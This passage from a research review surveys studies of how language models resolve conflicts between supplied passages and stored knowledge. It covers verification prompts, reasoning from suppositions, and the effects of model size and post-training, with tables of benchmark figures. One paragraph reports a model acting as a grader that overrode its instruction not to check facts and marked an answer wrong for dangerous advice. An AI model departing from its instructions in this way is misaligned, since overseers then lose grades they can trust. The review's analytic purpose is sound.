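| Plain question | 35.2% | 53.3% | 7.0% |
| "Based on the given text" | 16.6% | 41.0% | 4.9% |
| Written instruction | 17.7% | 40.8% | 6.8% |
| Bob's opinion | 11.0% | 32.1% | 3.9% |
| Bob's opinion and instruction | 9.1% | 29.3% | 3.0% |

Zhou and colleagues also changed the question to ask what Bob thinks, and that change probably explains most of the drop from 35.2% to 11.0%. Lady Gaga can have performed at the Super Bowl while Bob thinks that Bosco did, so the answer "Bosco" no longer contradicts anything the model has stored. The drop therefore doesn't mean that the passage became more credible to the model. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, where the question was still about the world, the words "My brother believes" made a claim less persuasive.

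The worked examples had an even larger effect. The model relied on its memory more in the test when the examples used unaltered passages than when they used altered ones. It could have answered the unaltered examples from memory, but it had to read the altered passages to get the expected answers. Fine-tuned readers showed the same pattern after training on good or poor passages, but here a few examples in the prompt were enough to produce it.

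The wording about Bob barely reduced accuracy when the passage was unaltered. The model's reply contained the correct answer 91.3% of the time, compared with 92.1% for the plain question. The wording also made Llama-2-7B-chat more faithful, lowering its memorization ratio from 44.6% to 16.4%. On a different task, naming the relation between two entities in a text, it lowered text-davinci-003's ratio only from 22.5% to 20.5%.

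Asking for Bob's opinion also helped the model choose "I don't know" when a passage contained no answer. Zhou and colleagues used 113 multiple-choice questions about recent news, 50 of which the retrieved documents did not answer. On those, text-davinci-003 correctly chose "I don't know" 30.6% of the time when asked plainly and 83.3% of the time when asked for Bob's opinion.

The researchers assumed that the supplied passage was reliable. Their method suits someone who wants to extract information from a contract or a medical record. It would not help someone find out whether a web page is a hoax, because the answer given as Bob's opinion would simply repeat the page's claims.

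### The same conflict in five tasks

In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2026) kept the conflicting facts the same and changed what the model had to do with them. They used questions with two documented answers, taken from Wan and colleagues' disputed questions and from a collection of contradictions in Wikipedia. They treated an answer as stored if the model confirmed it and rejected the other in every wording of a yes–no question.

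Each question came with passages of different plausibility. One passage supported the model's own answer. A real passage supporting the rival answer served as a plausible contradiction, and GPT-4o wrote an implausible one. For example, a model might have learned that boulders from an asteroid impact made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. In a plausible contradiction, the cause would be the gravity of Mars, and in an implausible one, it would be a dance party.

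In the simplest task, the model had to copy the sentence that answered the question. Another task required it to answer only from the passage, and a third required it to ignore the passage and answer only from its own knowledge. The last two tasks required both answers. In one, the model saw only a passage that contradicted its knowledge, and in the other, it saw one passage supporting each answer.

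The researchers tested GPT-5.2 and five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-14B on the three tasks that require one source. The copying score measures overlap with the expected sentence, and the other scores are percentages of correct answers. In the own-knowledge task, an answer counts as correct if it matches the one the model had confirmed earlier, whether or not it is true.

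| Task | Passage agrees | Plausible contradiction | Plausible, with explanation | Implausible contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the relevant sentence | 78.4 | 79.5 | 82.8 | 81.2 |
| Answer only from the passage | 87.4 | 70.2 | 85.5 | 41.6 |
| Answer only from own knowledge | 76.7 | 25.7 | 4.1 | 48.4 |

Contradiction didn't interfere with copying, but it lowered scores on the other two tasks. Qwen2.5-14B used its stored knowledge when it was supposed to use only the passage, and used the passage when it was supposed to ignore it. GPT-5.2 also used the passage when it was supposed to ignore it. On the own-knowledge task, it scored 89.2% with an agreeing passage, 33.7% with a plausible contradiction, and 71.8% with an implausible one.

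All six models were better at ignoring implausible passages than plausible ones. When they had to answer from the passage, only three of the five open models did worse with implausible passages than with plausible ones.

Another test varied how forcefully the prompt stated the rule, from "Try to answer based on" to "You MUST strictly and exclusively use". Compared with a neutral wording, the strongest wording raised Mistral-7B's average score from 46.5 to 49.5 but lowered OLMo2-7B's from 44.5 to 30.8. Sun and colleagues conclude that the pattern of losses stayed the same. For Mistral, that holds on the own-knowledge task, but on the passage-only task it scored higher with plausible contradictions (54–58) than with agreeing passages (44–46), the reverse of the main experiment. The evidence for a loss is therefore stronger on the own-knowledge task than on the passage-only task.

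The open models almost never gave both answers when the task required both. When the contradiction was plausible and there was no second passage, at most 2.1% of their responses exactly matched the expected pair of answers. Their partial-credit scores were much higher, at around 60, but under the usual formula a response that names only one of two correct answers earns 67.

### Why explanations and repetition help and harm

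The researchers then added an explanation to the plausible contradictions. For the most common occupation in the village of Kodimunai, for example, one documented answer is fishing and another is jobs in fields such as IT and medicine. According to the explanation, better education and links to nearby cities had drawn residents into professional work. These explanations supported the passage's answer, which helped Qwen2.5-14B on the passage-only task but reduced its own-knowledge score from 25.7% to 4.1%.

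An explanation also makes a passage longer, so the researchers compared it with repeating the original passage to about the same length. On the passage-only task, repetition worked about as well as the explanation or better. It also distracted the models less on the own-knowledge task, although the paper's abstract describes explanations and repetition as equally harmful there. On the tasks that required both answers, repetition reduced the number of errors but made the remaining ones more one-sided. When a model saw a passage for each answer, the share of errors that gave only the contrary answer rose from 23.1% to 48.1%.

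The reported effect of plausibility differs between versions of the paper. In the first version, *What Is Seen Cannot Be Unseen* (2025), Sun and colleagues tested only three 7-billion-parameter models and reported that scores fell steadily as passages became less plausible. Those scores appear to be running averages. For Mistral-7B on the passage-only task, the final version gives 65.3 for agreeing passages, 28.5 for plausible contradictions, 42.2 for explained ones and 38.2 for implausible ones. The first version gives 65.3, 46.9, 45.3 and 43.5, each of which is the average of the final version's scores up to that point. The other scores in the first version's main table follow the same pattern, so averaging produced much of the steady decline.

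The final version still contains a table with this pattern, for questions the models had mastered, so that table can't confirm the main results. In it, OLMo2-7B's scores on each of three tasks are 100, 50, 33.3 and 25, which are the running averages of a perfect score followed by three zeros.

### Models as judges

Researchers often have a language model grade free-text answers against a reference answer. This is a passage-only task, since the model should accept the reference even if it has learned a different answer. Sun and colleagues compared GPT-4o's grades with those of two human graders on 50 answers. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.90 between the two humans and 0.79 between GPT-4o and the humans.

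In one disagreement, the question was whether you can treat a toothache at home, and the reference answer was "Yes". The graded response agreed but repeated the passage's advice to use sandpaper and motor oil. GPT-4o marked it wrong because the advice was dangerous, although it was under instructions not to check facts. Most people would want an assistant to object to such advice, but when a judge does so, its grade no longer measures agreement with the reference answer.

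Fifty answers are too few to show how often this happens, and some of the disagreements may have had other causes. Sun and colleagues suspect that stronger models could be worse judges because GPT-5.2 did worse under conflict, but they did not test GPT-5.2 as a judge.

### Checking a passage and giving it priority

Developers who worry about bad documents often instruct a model to check whether a passage is reliable before using it. Many prompts combine this with an instruction to give the passage priority over the model's stored answer if the two disagree, but a prompt can include either instruction without the other.

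Lai and Huang (2026) studied such prompts in *FutureBench*, using 3,629 English questions about news events. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote three passages of similar length. One supported the correct answer, another supported a false answer, and the third lacked the information needed to answer. The researchers also asked each model every question closed-book, without a passage.

The baseline prompt warned that the passage might be wrong and told the model to give the answer it believed if the passage and its own knowledge disagreed. The "Verify" prompt told the model to check whether the passage was sufficient, consistent and trustworthy, and to abstain otherwise. But this prompt also made the passage "the primary basis" for the decision and allowed the model to use its own knowledge only to spot obvious problems.

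One question was whom Joe Biden nominated as health secretary in December 2020. In the false passage, the nominee was Julian Castro. OpenAI's o4-mini correctly answered Xavier Becerra without a passage and again with the baseline prompt, but it answered Castro under Verify.

The table shows how often each model adopted the false answer and how often it answered correctly from a true passage. The earlier events date from January 2020 to April 2024, before the models' knowledge cutoffs (the dates when their training data end), and the later ones date from November 2024 to April 2026, after the cutoffs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available when the researchers ran the questions about the earlier events.

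| Model | Earlier events, false answer: baseline | Verify | Earlier events, true passage correct: baseline | Verify | Later events, false answer: baseline | Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9% | 86.8% | 77.4% | 55.9% | 93.4% | 89.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 86.8% | 82.9% | 65.0% | 88.8% | 76.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82.1% | 91.6% | 84.2% | 65.8% | 94.1% | 94.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% | 74.8% | 92.3% | 62.5% | 92.0% | 91.2% |
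| o4-mini | 33.9% | 87.0% | 85.8% | 64.2% | 80.5% | 94.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | – | – | – | – | 71.6% | 60.9% |

On the earlier events, Verify made every model worse with both kinds of passage. The models adopted more false answers mainly because they gave up correct ones. Of the GPT-5.1 responses that switched to the false answer, 92.2% had been correct under the baseline prompt. GPT-5.1's rate of false answers rose by 37.3 percentage points on questions it could answer without a passage and by 13.9 points on the others.

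When given true passages, the models mostly abstained on questions they had previously answered correctly. Both failures could happen on the same question. Asked which caucus the politicians Greene and Gosar tried to form in 2021, o4-mini gave the false passage's answer, "Freedom First Caucus," but declined to answer when the true passage named the America First Caucus.

Under Verify, every model gave the false passage's answer more often than the true passage's, even on the later events, about which it knew little. On those events, GPT-5.1 gave the false passage's answer 91.2% of the time and the true passage's 78.0%. It is strange for a check to reject true passages more often than false ones, and the cause may be that the false passages stated their answers more clearly. The automatic checks tested only whether each passage contained the right words, and no human graded the answers. Comparing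 two prompts on the same passage avoids this problem, so the increase in false answers is more reliable than the contrast between true and false passages.

Gemini 3 Flash also judged the answers, which raises the problem Sun and colleagues describe. A second judge, GPT-5.1, agreed with it on 92% of a sample of 200 answers and 99.4% of a set of 6,314. This agreement makes careless grading unlikely, but two language models could share a bias.

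### What the later events reveal

Without a passage, the models answered only 1.3–10.0% of the questions on the later events correctly, so Verify could displace few correct answers. The baseline prompt told the models to give the answer they believed, but they usually had no information besides the passage. Under that prompt, GPT-5.1 adopted 92.0% of the false answers on the later events, compared with 42.7% on the earlier ones. The odds account predicts this, because a reader with no view of its own should accept a coherent passage.

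Under Verify, three models adopted fewer false answers about the later events, mostly because they abstained instead. Of the 247 responses in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet dropped a false answer, 243 became abstentions and 4 became correct. Its accuracy when given true passages also fell, from 71.6% to 56.0%.

Only o4-mini adopted more false answers. It also answered the most questions correctly without a passage (10.0%), partly because some questions about later events depend on older facts. For instance, Microsoft ended support for Windows 10 in October 2025, and o4-mini gave the correct date without a passage but adopted a false date in 2028 under Verify. The researchers took 31 questions that o4-mini had answered correctly without a passage but falsely under Verify, and asked it to state what it knew before answering. It still gave the false answer to 27 of them and didn't mention its earlier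 answer or a conflict.

Lai and Huang compared four prompts on 902 of the later questions to separate the effect of asking for a check from the effect of giving the passage priority. The "passage-first" prompt gave the passage priority without asking for a check. The "soft" prompt told the model to weigh both sources and prefer its own knowledge if the passage seemed wrong. The table shows how often the models adopted the false answer.

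| Prompt | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 4 Maverick | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-5.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 95.1% | 90.7% | 95.1% | 93.6% | 82.3% |
| Passage-first | 97.0% | 96.7% | 97.5% | 97.0% | 97.3% |
| Verify | 92.2% | 79.2% | 95.0% | 92.8% | 95.6% |
| Soft | 94.6% | 92.0% | 94.5% | 92.7% | 69.0% |

Passage-first, which gives the passage priority, raised the adoption of false answers in all five models. Verify adds a check to that instruction, and the check lowered adoption in all five. For o4-mini, giving the passage priority added 15.1 points and the check removed only 1.8. For Llama, the figures were 6.0 and 17.5. Overall, Verify therefore raised adoption in o4-mini and lowered it in Llama.

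The researchers acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect because the prompts also differ in wording. If the passage is inadequate, Passage-first allows the model to use its own knowledge, while Verify tells it to abstain, so some of the reduction attributed to checking may come from the instruction to abstain. The comparison also used only later events. Its results suggest that priority is the likely cause of the large increases on earlier events, but nobody ran Passage-first on those questions.

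### A warning that restored most answers

Lai and Huang also tried a prompt that warned the model about deliberately misleading passages and told it to prioritize its own knowledge. On the earlier events, this restored 546 of the 552 correct answers that GPT-5.1 had lost under Verify (98.9%), and 611 of the 707 that o4-mini had lost (86.4%). The other three models recovered 82.5–94.7% of theirs.

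The baseline prompt had also favored the model's own knowledge, so some of this recovery just reverses the change in priority. But the warning prompt also did better than the baseline. On questions the model could answer without a passage, false answers fell from 33.1% to 12.9% for GPT-5.1 and from 63.2% to 29.8% for DeepSeek-V3. Accuracy with true passages on the earlier events stayed within one point of the baseline.

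On the 902 later questions, whose answers o4-mini had not learned, it adopted 75.2% of the false answers under the warning prompt, down from 82.3% under the baseline. Another prompt, which told o4-mini to answer from its own knowledge before comparing that answer with the passage, did not lower this rate (84.1%).

The experiment provides less evidence about how models handle corrections. The warning prompt told models that a passage contradicting their knowledge was probably wrong, which is bad advice when a fact has changed since training. But the later questions mostly concerned new events, about which the models had little stored knowledge for a true passage to correct. A fairer test would include questions that the model confidently answers with outdated information.

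### What a default prompt measures

When a prompt gives a passage and a question without saying whether to answer from the passage or from learned knowledge, the model's answer depends partly on what kind of request the prompt resembles. Passages followed by questions are common in reading tests, where the passage is right by definition, but they also occur in fact-checking, where it may well be wrong. The context-following rate under a default prompt therefore partly measures which source the model infers the user wants. Fouilhé and colleagues found that even the wording of the question caused large swings across their 31 models.

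That guess can't account for everything, because models also fail to obey prompts that name the source to use. GPT-5.2 gave its own answer only 33.7% of the time when it had to ignore a plausible contradiction. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) gives further evidence of a less deliberate influence. A counterfactual statement in the prompt cut the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 79.4% to 22.4%, but accuracy also fell when the added text was the model's own earlier answer, which gives no sign that the user wants a different one.

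An experimenter can partly separate these influences by running the same items with three prompts: one that states no priority, one that tells the model to use only the passage, and one that tells it to use only its own knowledge. A clearer prompt may be enough if the model follows both instructions and defaults to the passage when given neither, but not if it follows the passage even when told to use only its own knowledge.

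## Tests of reasoning from a supposed premise

When a user asks a model to suppose something, following the premise is correct and doesn't spread misinformation. The model has to determine which of its stored facts the premise replaces and which it still needs.

### One supposition, step by step

Take the question "Suppose Paris were in Italy. What would be the capital of the country that contains the Louvre?" To answer it, a model has to combine three facts:

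1. The Louvre is in Paris. The model has learned this, and the supposition doesn't affect it.
2. Paris is in Italy. The model has learned that Paris is in France, and must suspend that fact.
3. The capital of Italy is Rome. The prompt doesn't mention this, so the model has to return to its stored knowledge.

The correct answer is Rome. A model that ignores the supposition goes from the Louvre to Paris to France, and answers "Paris". A model that relies too heavily on the supposition may repeat the country it names, and answer "Italy". *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* calls these two failures context-ignoring and context-overfitting.

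A model can answer some of these questions correctly by copying a name from the prompt, without reasoning from the premise. One question in that paper, by Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, is which country the Eiffel Tower would be in if Paris were in Italy, and the answer is Italy. Another is what language people would speak in Paris if it were in Spain. The correct answer is Spanish, while a model that ignored the premise would answer French and one that copied from it would answer Spain.

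A supposition also leaves some questions open. "Which country's capital region would contain the Louvre?" has no definite answer if Paris is in Italy, because the premise doesn't settle whether Paris is still a capital. Even the answer "Paris" to the original question could come from a model that accepted the premise and inferred that Italy would make such a large city its capital. An experimenter would have to ask for the intermediate steps to find out whether the model had reasoned this way.

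### Following the premise or its vocabulary

Li, Yu and Ettinger (2023), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, tested whether models follow a supposition or just react to the words in it. They gave five models short texts and compared the probabilities each model assigned to two possible endings. One text begins "If cats were vegetarians, people would love them" and then says families would feed cats with either "fish" or "cabbages". Under the supposition, "cabbages" is the right ending. The researchers took 128 items from a psychological experiment on reading and generated another 10,720 by varying the animals, foods and grammar in templates.

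A model might choose "cabbages" only because "vegetarians" appears nearby. To control for this, Li and colleagues kept the supposition but began the next sentence with "In reality", which makes "fish" the right ending. A model that relies on word association will still prefer "cabbages". The table shows how often each model preferred endings like "cabbages" on the generated items.

| Model | No supposition (fish is right) | Supposition (cabbages is right) | Supposition, then "In reality" (fish is right) |
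|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 31.5% | 53.7% | 51.9% |
| GPT-3 | 14.7% | 71.3% | 28.0% |
| BERT | 35.2% | 34.2% | 39.4% |
| RoBERTa | 47.2% | 61.4% | 57.3% |
| MPNet | 36.6% | 66.9% | 58.1% |

Word association could account for about 70% of MPNet's apparent success at reasoning from the supposition. The supposition raised the model's preference for cabbages by 30.3 percentage points, and 21.5 of those points remained after "In reality". By the same calculation, word association could account for about 70% of the apparent success in RoBERTa, 92% in GPT-2 and 23% in GPT-3. BERT showed no apparent success.

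GPT-3 (text-davinci-003, which Zhou and colleagues also used) did worse on the original psychological items. Its preference for the supposed ending fell only from 68.8% to 56.2% after "In reality". The percentages suggest that each condition had 32 sentences, which would make this a difference of four sentences.

A third test replaced "cats" with "pets" so that stored knowledge wouldn't help, since nobody can say in advance what unspecified pets eat. "If the pets were vegetarians" implies that they aren't, so a following sentence that begins "In fact" should end with fish. After "Because the pets are vegetarians", it should end with cabbages. On the generated items, GPT-3 preferred fish 47.6% of the time after "if" and 32.2% after "because". For the other four models, the two rates differed by at most 9 points.

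Even GPT-3's sensitivity to "if" was fragile. On a more balanced selection of items, it preferred "fish" 34.8% of the time after "if" and 27.3% after "because". When the researchers changed "vegetables" to "vegetables rather than meat" in both versions, the figures rose to 48.5% and 47.0%. The extra words didn't change what followed from either sentence, but they put the word "meat" closer to "fish".

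Li and colleagues also report that models followed suppositions better where their knowledge of the real world was stronger, with correlations between 0.61 and 0.91. This would be surprising, because well-learned facts are usually harder to override with a prompt. However, the paper describes both measures as the gap between the supposed ending and the realistic one, first without the supposition and then with it. If the researchers subtracted in the same order both times, a positive correlation means only that items that leaned more towards the supposed ending without the supposition also did so with it. That would show that learned preferences persist under a supposition, which is nearly the opposite of the paper's conclusion.

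### Keeping the supposition out of the real world

A model that accepts a supposition must also be able to drop it when it no longer applies. Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2024), in *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge*, tested this with very short texts and questions about what was actually the case. The models were GPT-4, Llama 2, Mixtral and two versions of GPT-3.5.

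The researchers began with 50 simple questions that ChatGPT could answer without being given a text, such as what Mary Wollstonecraft fought for. For each question, they wrote one sentence that agreed with the stored answer (women's rights), one that contradicted it (immigrants' rights), and one about an invented subject, "the Zogloxians". A model can have no stored answer about an invented subject, so the third sentence tests how well it understands the text when its knowledge can neither help nor interfere.

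They then rewrote each sentence so that it no longer answered the question. Some versions used "not" or "it is unlikely that", and others used "might have" or an "if" clause. In one text, the Zogloxians would have fought for women's rights if they had been part of a progressive society. The question was still what the Zogloxians fought for, and the prompt told the model to reply "None" if the text didn't contain the answer.

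With the invented subjects, all the models were almost perfect on plain statements, and all except Mixtral did fairly well with "not". They did far worse with "might" and "if". The researchers read ChatGPT's errors on the rewritten sentences and found that 94.6% came from treating the sentence as a plain statement and answering "women's rights". This is a kind of overfitting to the context, because the model presents a supposed claim as fact.

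Models were more likely to give the claim inside the "if" as the answer when it matched what they had learned. When the claim contradicted stored knowledge, most models were more likely to reply "None". That reply was correct, but the models apparently gave it for the wrong reason, since contradiction also made them reply "None" to plain statements that did answer the question. Llama 2 instead often gave its stored answer. For example, a stored answer to "The Deutsche Mark may be the currency of Germany now" would be "Euro", which is true but doesn't appear in the text.

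Llama 2, Mixtral and GPT-4 (with one of its two prompts) were hardly affected when plain statements contradicted their stored knowledge, but that knowledge did affect their answers when the sentence contained "might" or "if". Ordinary conflict experiments, which use only plain statements, can therefore overestimate how faithful models are to the context.

Telling the models to ignore their own knowledge helped most of them, and asking a second time whether the text contained evidence for the answer usually helped further. Neither removed the gap between plain and hypothetical sentences. Adding "Let's think step by step" improved some models' results and made others' worse. The test used only 50 sentences of each form, and the prompt allowed only a phrase from the text or "None" as an answer. This ruled out reasonable answers such as "possibly women's rights" when the text said the Zogloxians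 might have fought for women's rights.

### Whole passages with an impossible claim

Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2024), in *FaithEval*, used much longer texts. They took about 1,000 school science questions from ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice collection, and had a language model write several paragraphs of invented evidence for a wrong answer to each, such as the claim that wood is magnetic. They then told 18 chat models, all released by September 2024, to use only the information in that text.

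Without a passage, GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the questions correctly. With the passage and an explicit instruction to use it, GPT-4o gave the passage's answer only 47.5% of the time. People who tried a subset of the questions gave the passage's answer 95% of the time. The two GPT-4o figures use different answer keys, so the drop doesn't measure how much knowledge or understanding the model lost. A model that always gave the true answer would score 100% on the first test and 0% on the second.

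Ming and colleagues' prompt presented an invented claim as a document from a search, without asking the model to suppose it was true. Such a document could just as well be a hoax, and it is debatable whether a benchmark should reward false answers at all. Adding "Suppose that the following is true" to the same passages would help separate a model that can't follow the claim from one that is unwilling to repeat it. The benchmark also counted a response as correct if it mentioned the expected answer, so a model could have scored a point by stating the passage's claim and then disputing it.

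These questions require little reasoning, since the passage directly supports its answer. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) classifies FaithEval as single-hop, meaning each question takes one step to answer, and notes that it scores each item separately. The paper's own benchmark, PFaithBench, pairs a context that is sufficient to answer a question with one that isn't. To do well on a pair, a model has to answer from the first context and abstain on the second. This helps detect models that copy any suitable name from the text, which would score well on a test of counterfactual passages alone. PFaithBench also includes counterfactual contexts and questions that need several steps.

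### Combining a supposition with stored facts

The hardest step of the Louvre question is the third, where the model has to use a stored fact inside an imagined situation. In an early test of this skill, *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues changed rules instead of facts. They altered 11 familiar tasks, for example by asking for sums in base 9, where 5 + 6 is written 12, or by swapping the knights and bishops at the start of a chess game. They also asked a simpler question about each new rule, such as which number comes next in base 9, to check that the model had understood it.

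GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM 2 did better than chance on most of the altered tasks but consistently worse than on the ordinary versions. One task used logical arguments whose premises the researchers had rewritten to violate common sense. For example, "All fish live in trees, and trout are fish, so trout live in trees" is valid even though its first premise is false. The model has to judge whether the conclusion follows from the premises, regardless of whether it is true.

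Yamin and colleagues tested more directly how well models combine supposed and stored facts, using yes–no questions about causes, on which guessing would score 50%. They told the model to assume that one event causes another, then asked whether some event causes a further one. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-5 Thinking (a version that reasons in writing before it answers), and a copy of GPT-4o that they had fine-tuned on 160 suppositions with worked explanations.

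| Assumption | Example | GPT-4o and GPT-5 Thinking | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforces stored knowledge | Excessive rain causes flooding. Does it cause infrastructure damage? | 90–100% | 90–100% |
| Adds to it | Excessive rain makes Timmy eat vegetables. Does it improve his health? | 60–75% | About 90% |
| Contradicts it | Excessive rain makes deserts expand. Does it promote cactus growth? | Near 50% | Slightly higher |
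| Is irrelevant | Fatty food causes heart attacks. Does excessive rain lead to flooding? | High; GPT-5 Thinking nearly perfect | Higher than GPT-4o |

The models did well when they could answer from stored knowledge alone, but no better than guessing when they had to replace part of it. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step didn't solve the problem. Fine-tuning taught the model to use new information but helped little when the premise contradicted what it had learned. In Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuning also lowered accuracy when the premise was irrelevant to the question, which suggests that the model had learned to apply the premise regardless.

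Some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements. The prompt asked whether one event "logically" causes another, and a careful reader could deny that eating vegetables is enough to improve Timmy's health, or doubt that excessive rain would benefit cacti, however large the desert. Questions about places and capitals would have clearer answers. The researchers also assumed that the models had learned the causal links, so a wrong answer might come from a missing fact rather than a failure to set aside a known one.

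### Learning when the premise matters

To study the problem without the effects of commercial post-training, Yamin and colleagues trained small models from scratch on a network of invented entities and relations until the models could combine two facts they had never seen together. They then fine-tuned the models on suppositions. A third of these changed the first of the two facts needed for an answer, a third changed the second, and a third were irrelevant.

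The model soon learned to repeat the entity named in the supposition. This works whenever the supposition changes the second fact, as in the Eiffel Tower example, because the new entity is then the answer. It fails when the supposition is irrelevant, and the model never did well on such cases, although they made up a third of its fine-tuning examples.

Fine-tuning doesn't always have this effect. When the researchers instead taught the same kind of model to write out the intermediate facts, without giving it a supposition, it reached 100% accuracy. When suppositions were part of the training data from the start, accuracy approached 100% even on the hardest of the three types, and it rose faster if a special symbol marked the suppositions. The symbol presumably served the same purpose as the word "suppose".

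The small models relied too much on the premise, while GPT-4o and GPT-5 Thinking mostly failed when the premise contradicted stored knowledge. Yamin and colleagues attribute the difference to post-training that rewards commercial models for agreeing with known facts. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't compare a commercial model before and after such training.

### What reasoning models have changed

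GPT-5 Thinking's results suggest that writing out its reasoning is not enough to stop a model from ignoring the context. These results come from only one model, though, and the items it failed are the most debatable ones. In Jeripity Venkata's one-sentence tests, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 hardly ever ignored the premise, but those tests required only copying, which would count as overfitting in the Louvre question.

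Accepting a supposition and reasoning from it consistently also still appear to be separate skills. In the 2026 coin-toss experiment, most of the models used an assumed probability to answer one question but not another that had the same answer.

Today's reasoning models may not share every weakness of the older ones. The findings on "if" and "might" come from models released by early 2024, and those on arguments with absurd premises come from 2023. Both tests would be easy to repeat. For a question like the one about the Louvre, an experimenter should first check that the model has learned all the facts involved, then choose a premise that leads to a different answer depending on whether the model ignores it, copies it or reasons from it. Asking the same question with an irrelevant premise, such as New York being in Canada, would show whether the model can also ignore a supposition that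 doesn't affect the answer.

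## Comparisons across model size, post-training and reasoning

It is hard to predict whether a larger model is more likely than a smaller one to accept a premise that contradicts what it has learned. A larger model stores more facts and probably encodes them more strongly, which should make it more resistant. But it also understands text better, so it should make better use of the prompt. Larger T5 readers relied more on memory than smaller ones, but they were all versions of one old model, so the trend may not hold for others.

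### World capitals in small models

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, tested GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. A typical prompt stated that the capital of Poland is London and then asked for the capital of Poland. The researchers produced 62,992 prompts by pairing 248 countries with one another's capitals. They let the model write a sentence and checked which city it named.

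Larger models gave the stored answer more often. The increase appeared first for the countries that occur most often in Pythia's training text, then for rarer countries at larger model sizes.

Models also tended to reject a well-known capital such as Beijing and accept an obscure one such as Palikir, the capital of Micronesia. One possible reason is that "The capital of Poland is Beijing" contradicts two well-learned facts, what Poland's capital is and which country Beijing belongs to. In the T5 experiments, by contrast, famous replacements worked better than obscure ones.

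Pythia-1.4B gave the memorized capital 43% of the time and the one in the prompt 26%. The other 31% of its answers were neither, although Yu and colleagues report that models gave one of the two cities at least 80% of the time. They also counted every real capital as a memorized answer, whether or not the model had learned it.

### The same test on 31 models

In 2026, Fouilhé and colleagues repeated the experiment with 31 open models, the largest of which had 32 billion parameters. They used 47,299 prompts about capitals and added five other kinds of fact. Over all six kinds, the rank correlation between a model's size and its share of stored answers was +0.53. (It would be +1 if every larger model gave more stored answers than every smaller one.)

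The table gives the correlation for each kind of fact. Its other columns show how much post-training changed the share of stored answers, in percentage points, averaged over the sizes of each model.

| Kind of fact | Correlation with size | Qwen3 | Ministral-3 Instruct | Ministral-3 Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | +0.48 | −10.0 | +41.4 | −13.8 |
| Athlete's sport | +0.80 | −11.8 | +7.1 | −3.0 |
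| Book's author | +0.81 | −11.4 | +38.0 | +4.5 |
| Company headquarters | +0.77 | +0.1 | +12.1 | −2.4 |
| Company founder | +0.81 | −11.1 | +17.1 | +2.8 |
| Official language | +0.43 | −31.8 | +10.0 | −18.1 |
| All | +0.53 | −12.7 | +20.9 | −5.0 |

Some of the correlation arises because larger models have learned more of the facts. When the prompt contained no contrary statement, the smallest Pythia model recalled 13% of all the facts and the largest 53%. The correlation was weakest for capitals and official languages. Most of the models had learned these facts well, so they are better evidence of whether larger models still give the learned answer when the prompt contradicts it.

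The trend within a model family can also reverse. On average across the paper's figures for common and rare countries, Pythia-2.8B gives the stored capital 64% of the time, Pythia-6.9B 34% and Pythia-12B 44%. Yu and colleagues had tested models only up to 2.8 billion parameters, the size at which the share peaks.

Differences between model families can outweigh a tenfold difference in size. Averaged the same way, the 3-billion-parameter Instruct version of Ministral-3 gave the stored capital 87% of the time, compared with 12% for Qwen3-32B.

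### Small models may only be copying

Fouilhé and colleagues also changed the contrary sentence to "The capital of Poland is not London" and compared the probabilities of the two cities. The smallest Pythia model preferred the city in the prompt 96% of the time after the plain sentence and 97% of the time after the negated one. Evidently it was repeating the city from the prompt regardless of the negation. In Pythia-12B, the preference fell from 51% to 9% with the negation.

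A small model that often follows the context is therefore not necessarily treating the claim as true, and a larger model that follows the context less often may understand it better. This makes the two expectations about size compatible, at least in Pythia.

### Frequency, post-training and wording

Of the 31 models, 17 gave stored answers clearly more often for countries that people write about a lot. In Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, frequency made almost no difference. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that models trained on far more text than Pythia may have learned even rarely mentioned countries well. Their frequency measure, based on general word counts, may also poorly reflect how often countries appear in Qwen's private training text.

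The result for Qwen3-14B has a simpler explanation. The model gave the stored capital only about 1% of the time, too rarely to show an effect of how common the country is. This can't explain the result for Qwen3-32B, or for the version of the 14-billion-parameter model without post-training, which gave the stored capital about 28% of the time for both common and rare countries.

Post-training had no consistent effect. It generally lowered the share of stored answers in Qwen3 and raised it in Ministral-3 Instruct, but the effect varied widely around these averages. On book authors, it lowered the share by 59.8 points in Qwen3-8B and raised it by 7.2 points in Qwen3-14B. The researchers gave every model the same plain text, without the formatting normally put around a user's message in a chat model. This keeps the comparison with versions that had no post-training fair, but it differs from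 how people use assistants.

The wording of the question mattered more than post-training. The researchers tested five wordings with the same contrary sentence. The paper's abstract reports that wording alone changed the share of stored answers by up to 80 percentage points, but its main text reports up to 95. The larger figure comes from Qwen3-14B. It never preferred the stored capital in the question-and-answer format, but preferred it 95.0% of the time when the prompt continued "Of course, the capital of Poland is". For Qwen3-32B, the share rose from 2.1% to 95.2%.

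In GPT-2, changing the wording moved the share by only 7 to 16 points. In Pythia, the effect grew from 23 points in the smallest model to 90 in the largest. So a researcher who compares sizes with a single wording may be measuring how each model reacts to that wording. For example, the larger Qwen3 models would seem to follow the prompt almost every time with the standard question but only rarely with "Of course".

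### Adding text around the claim

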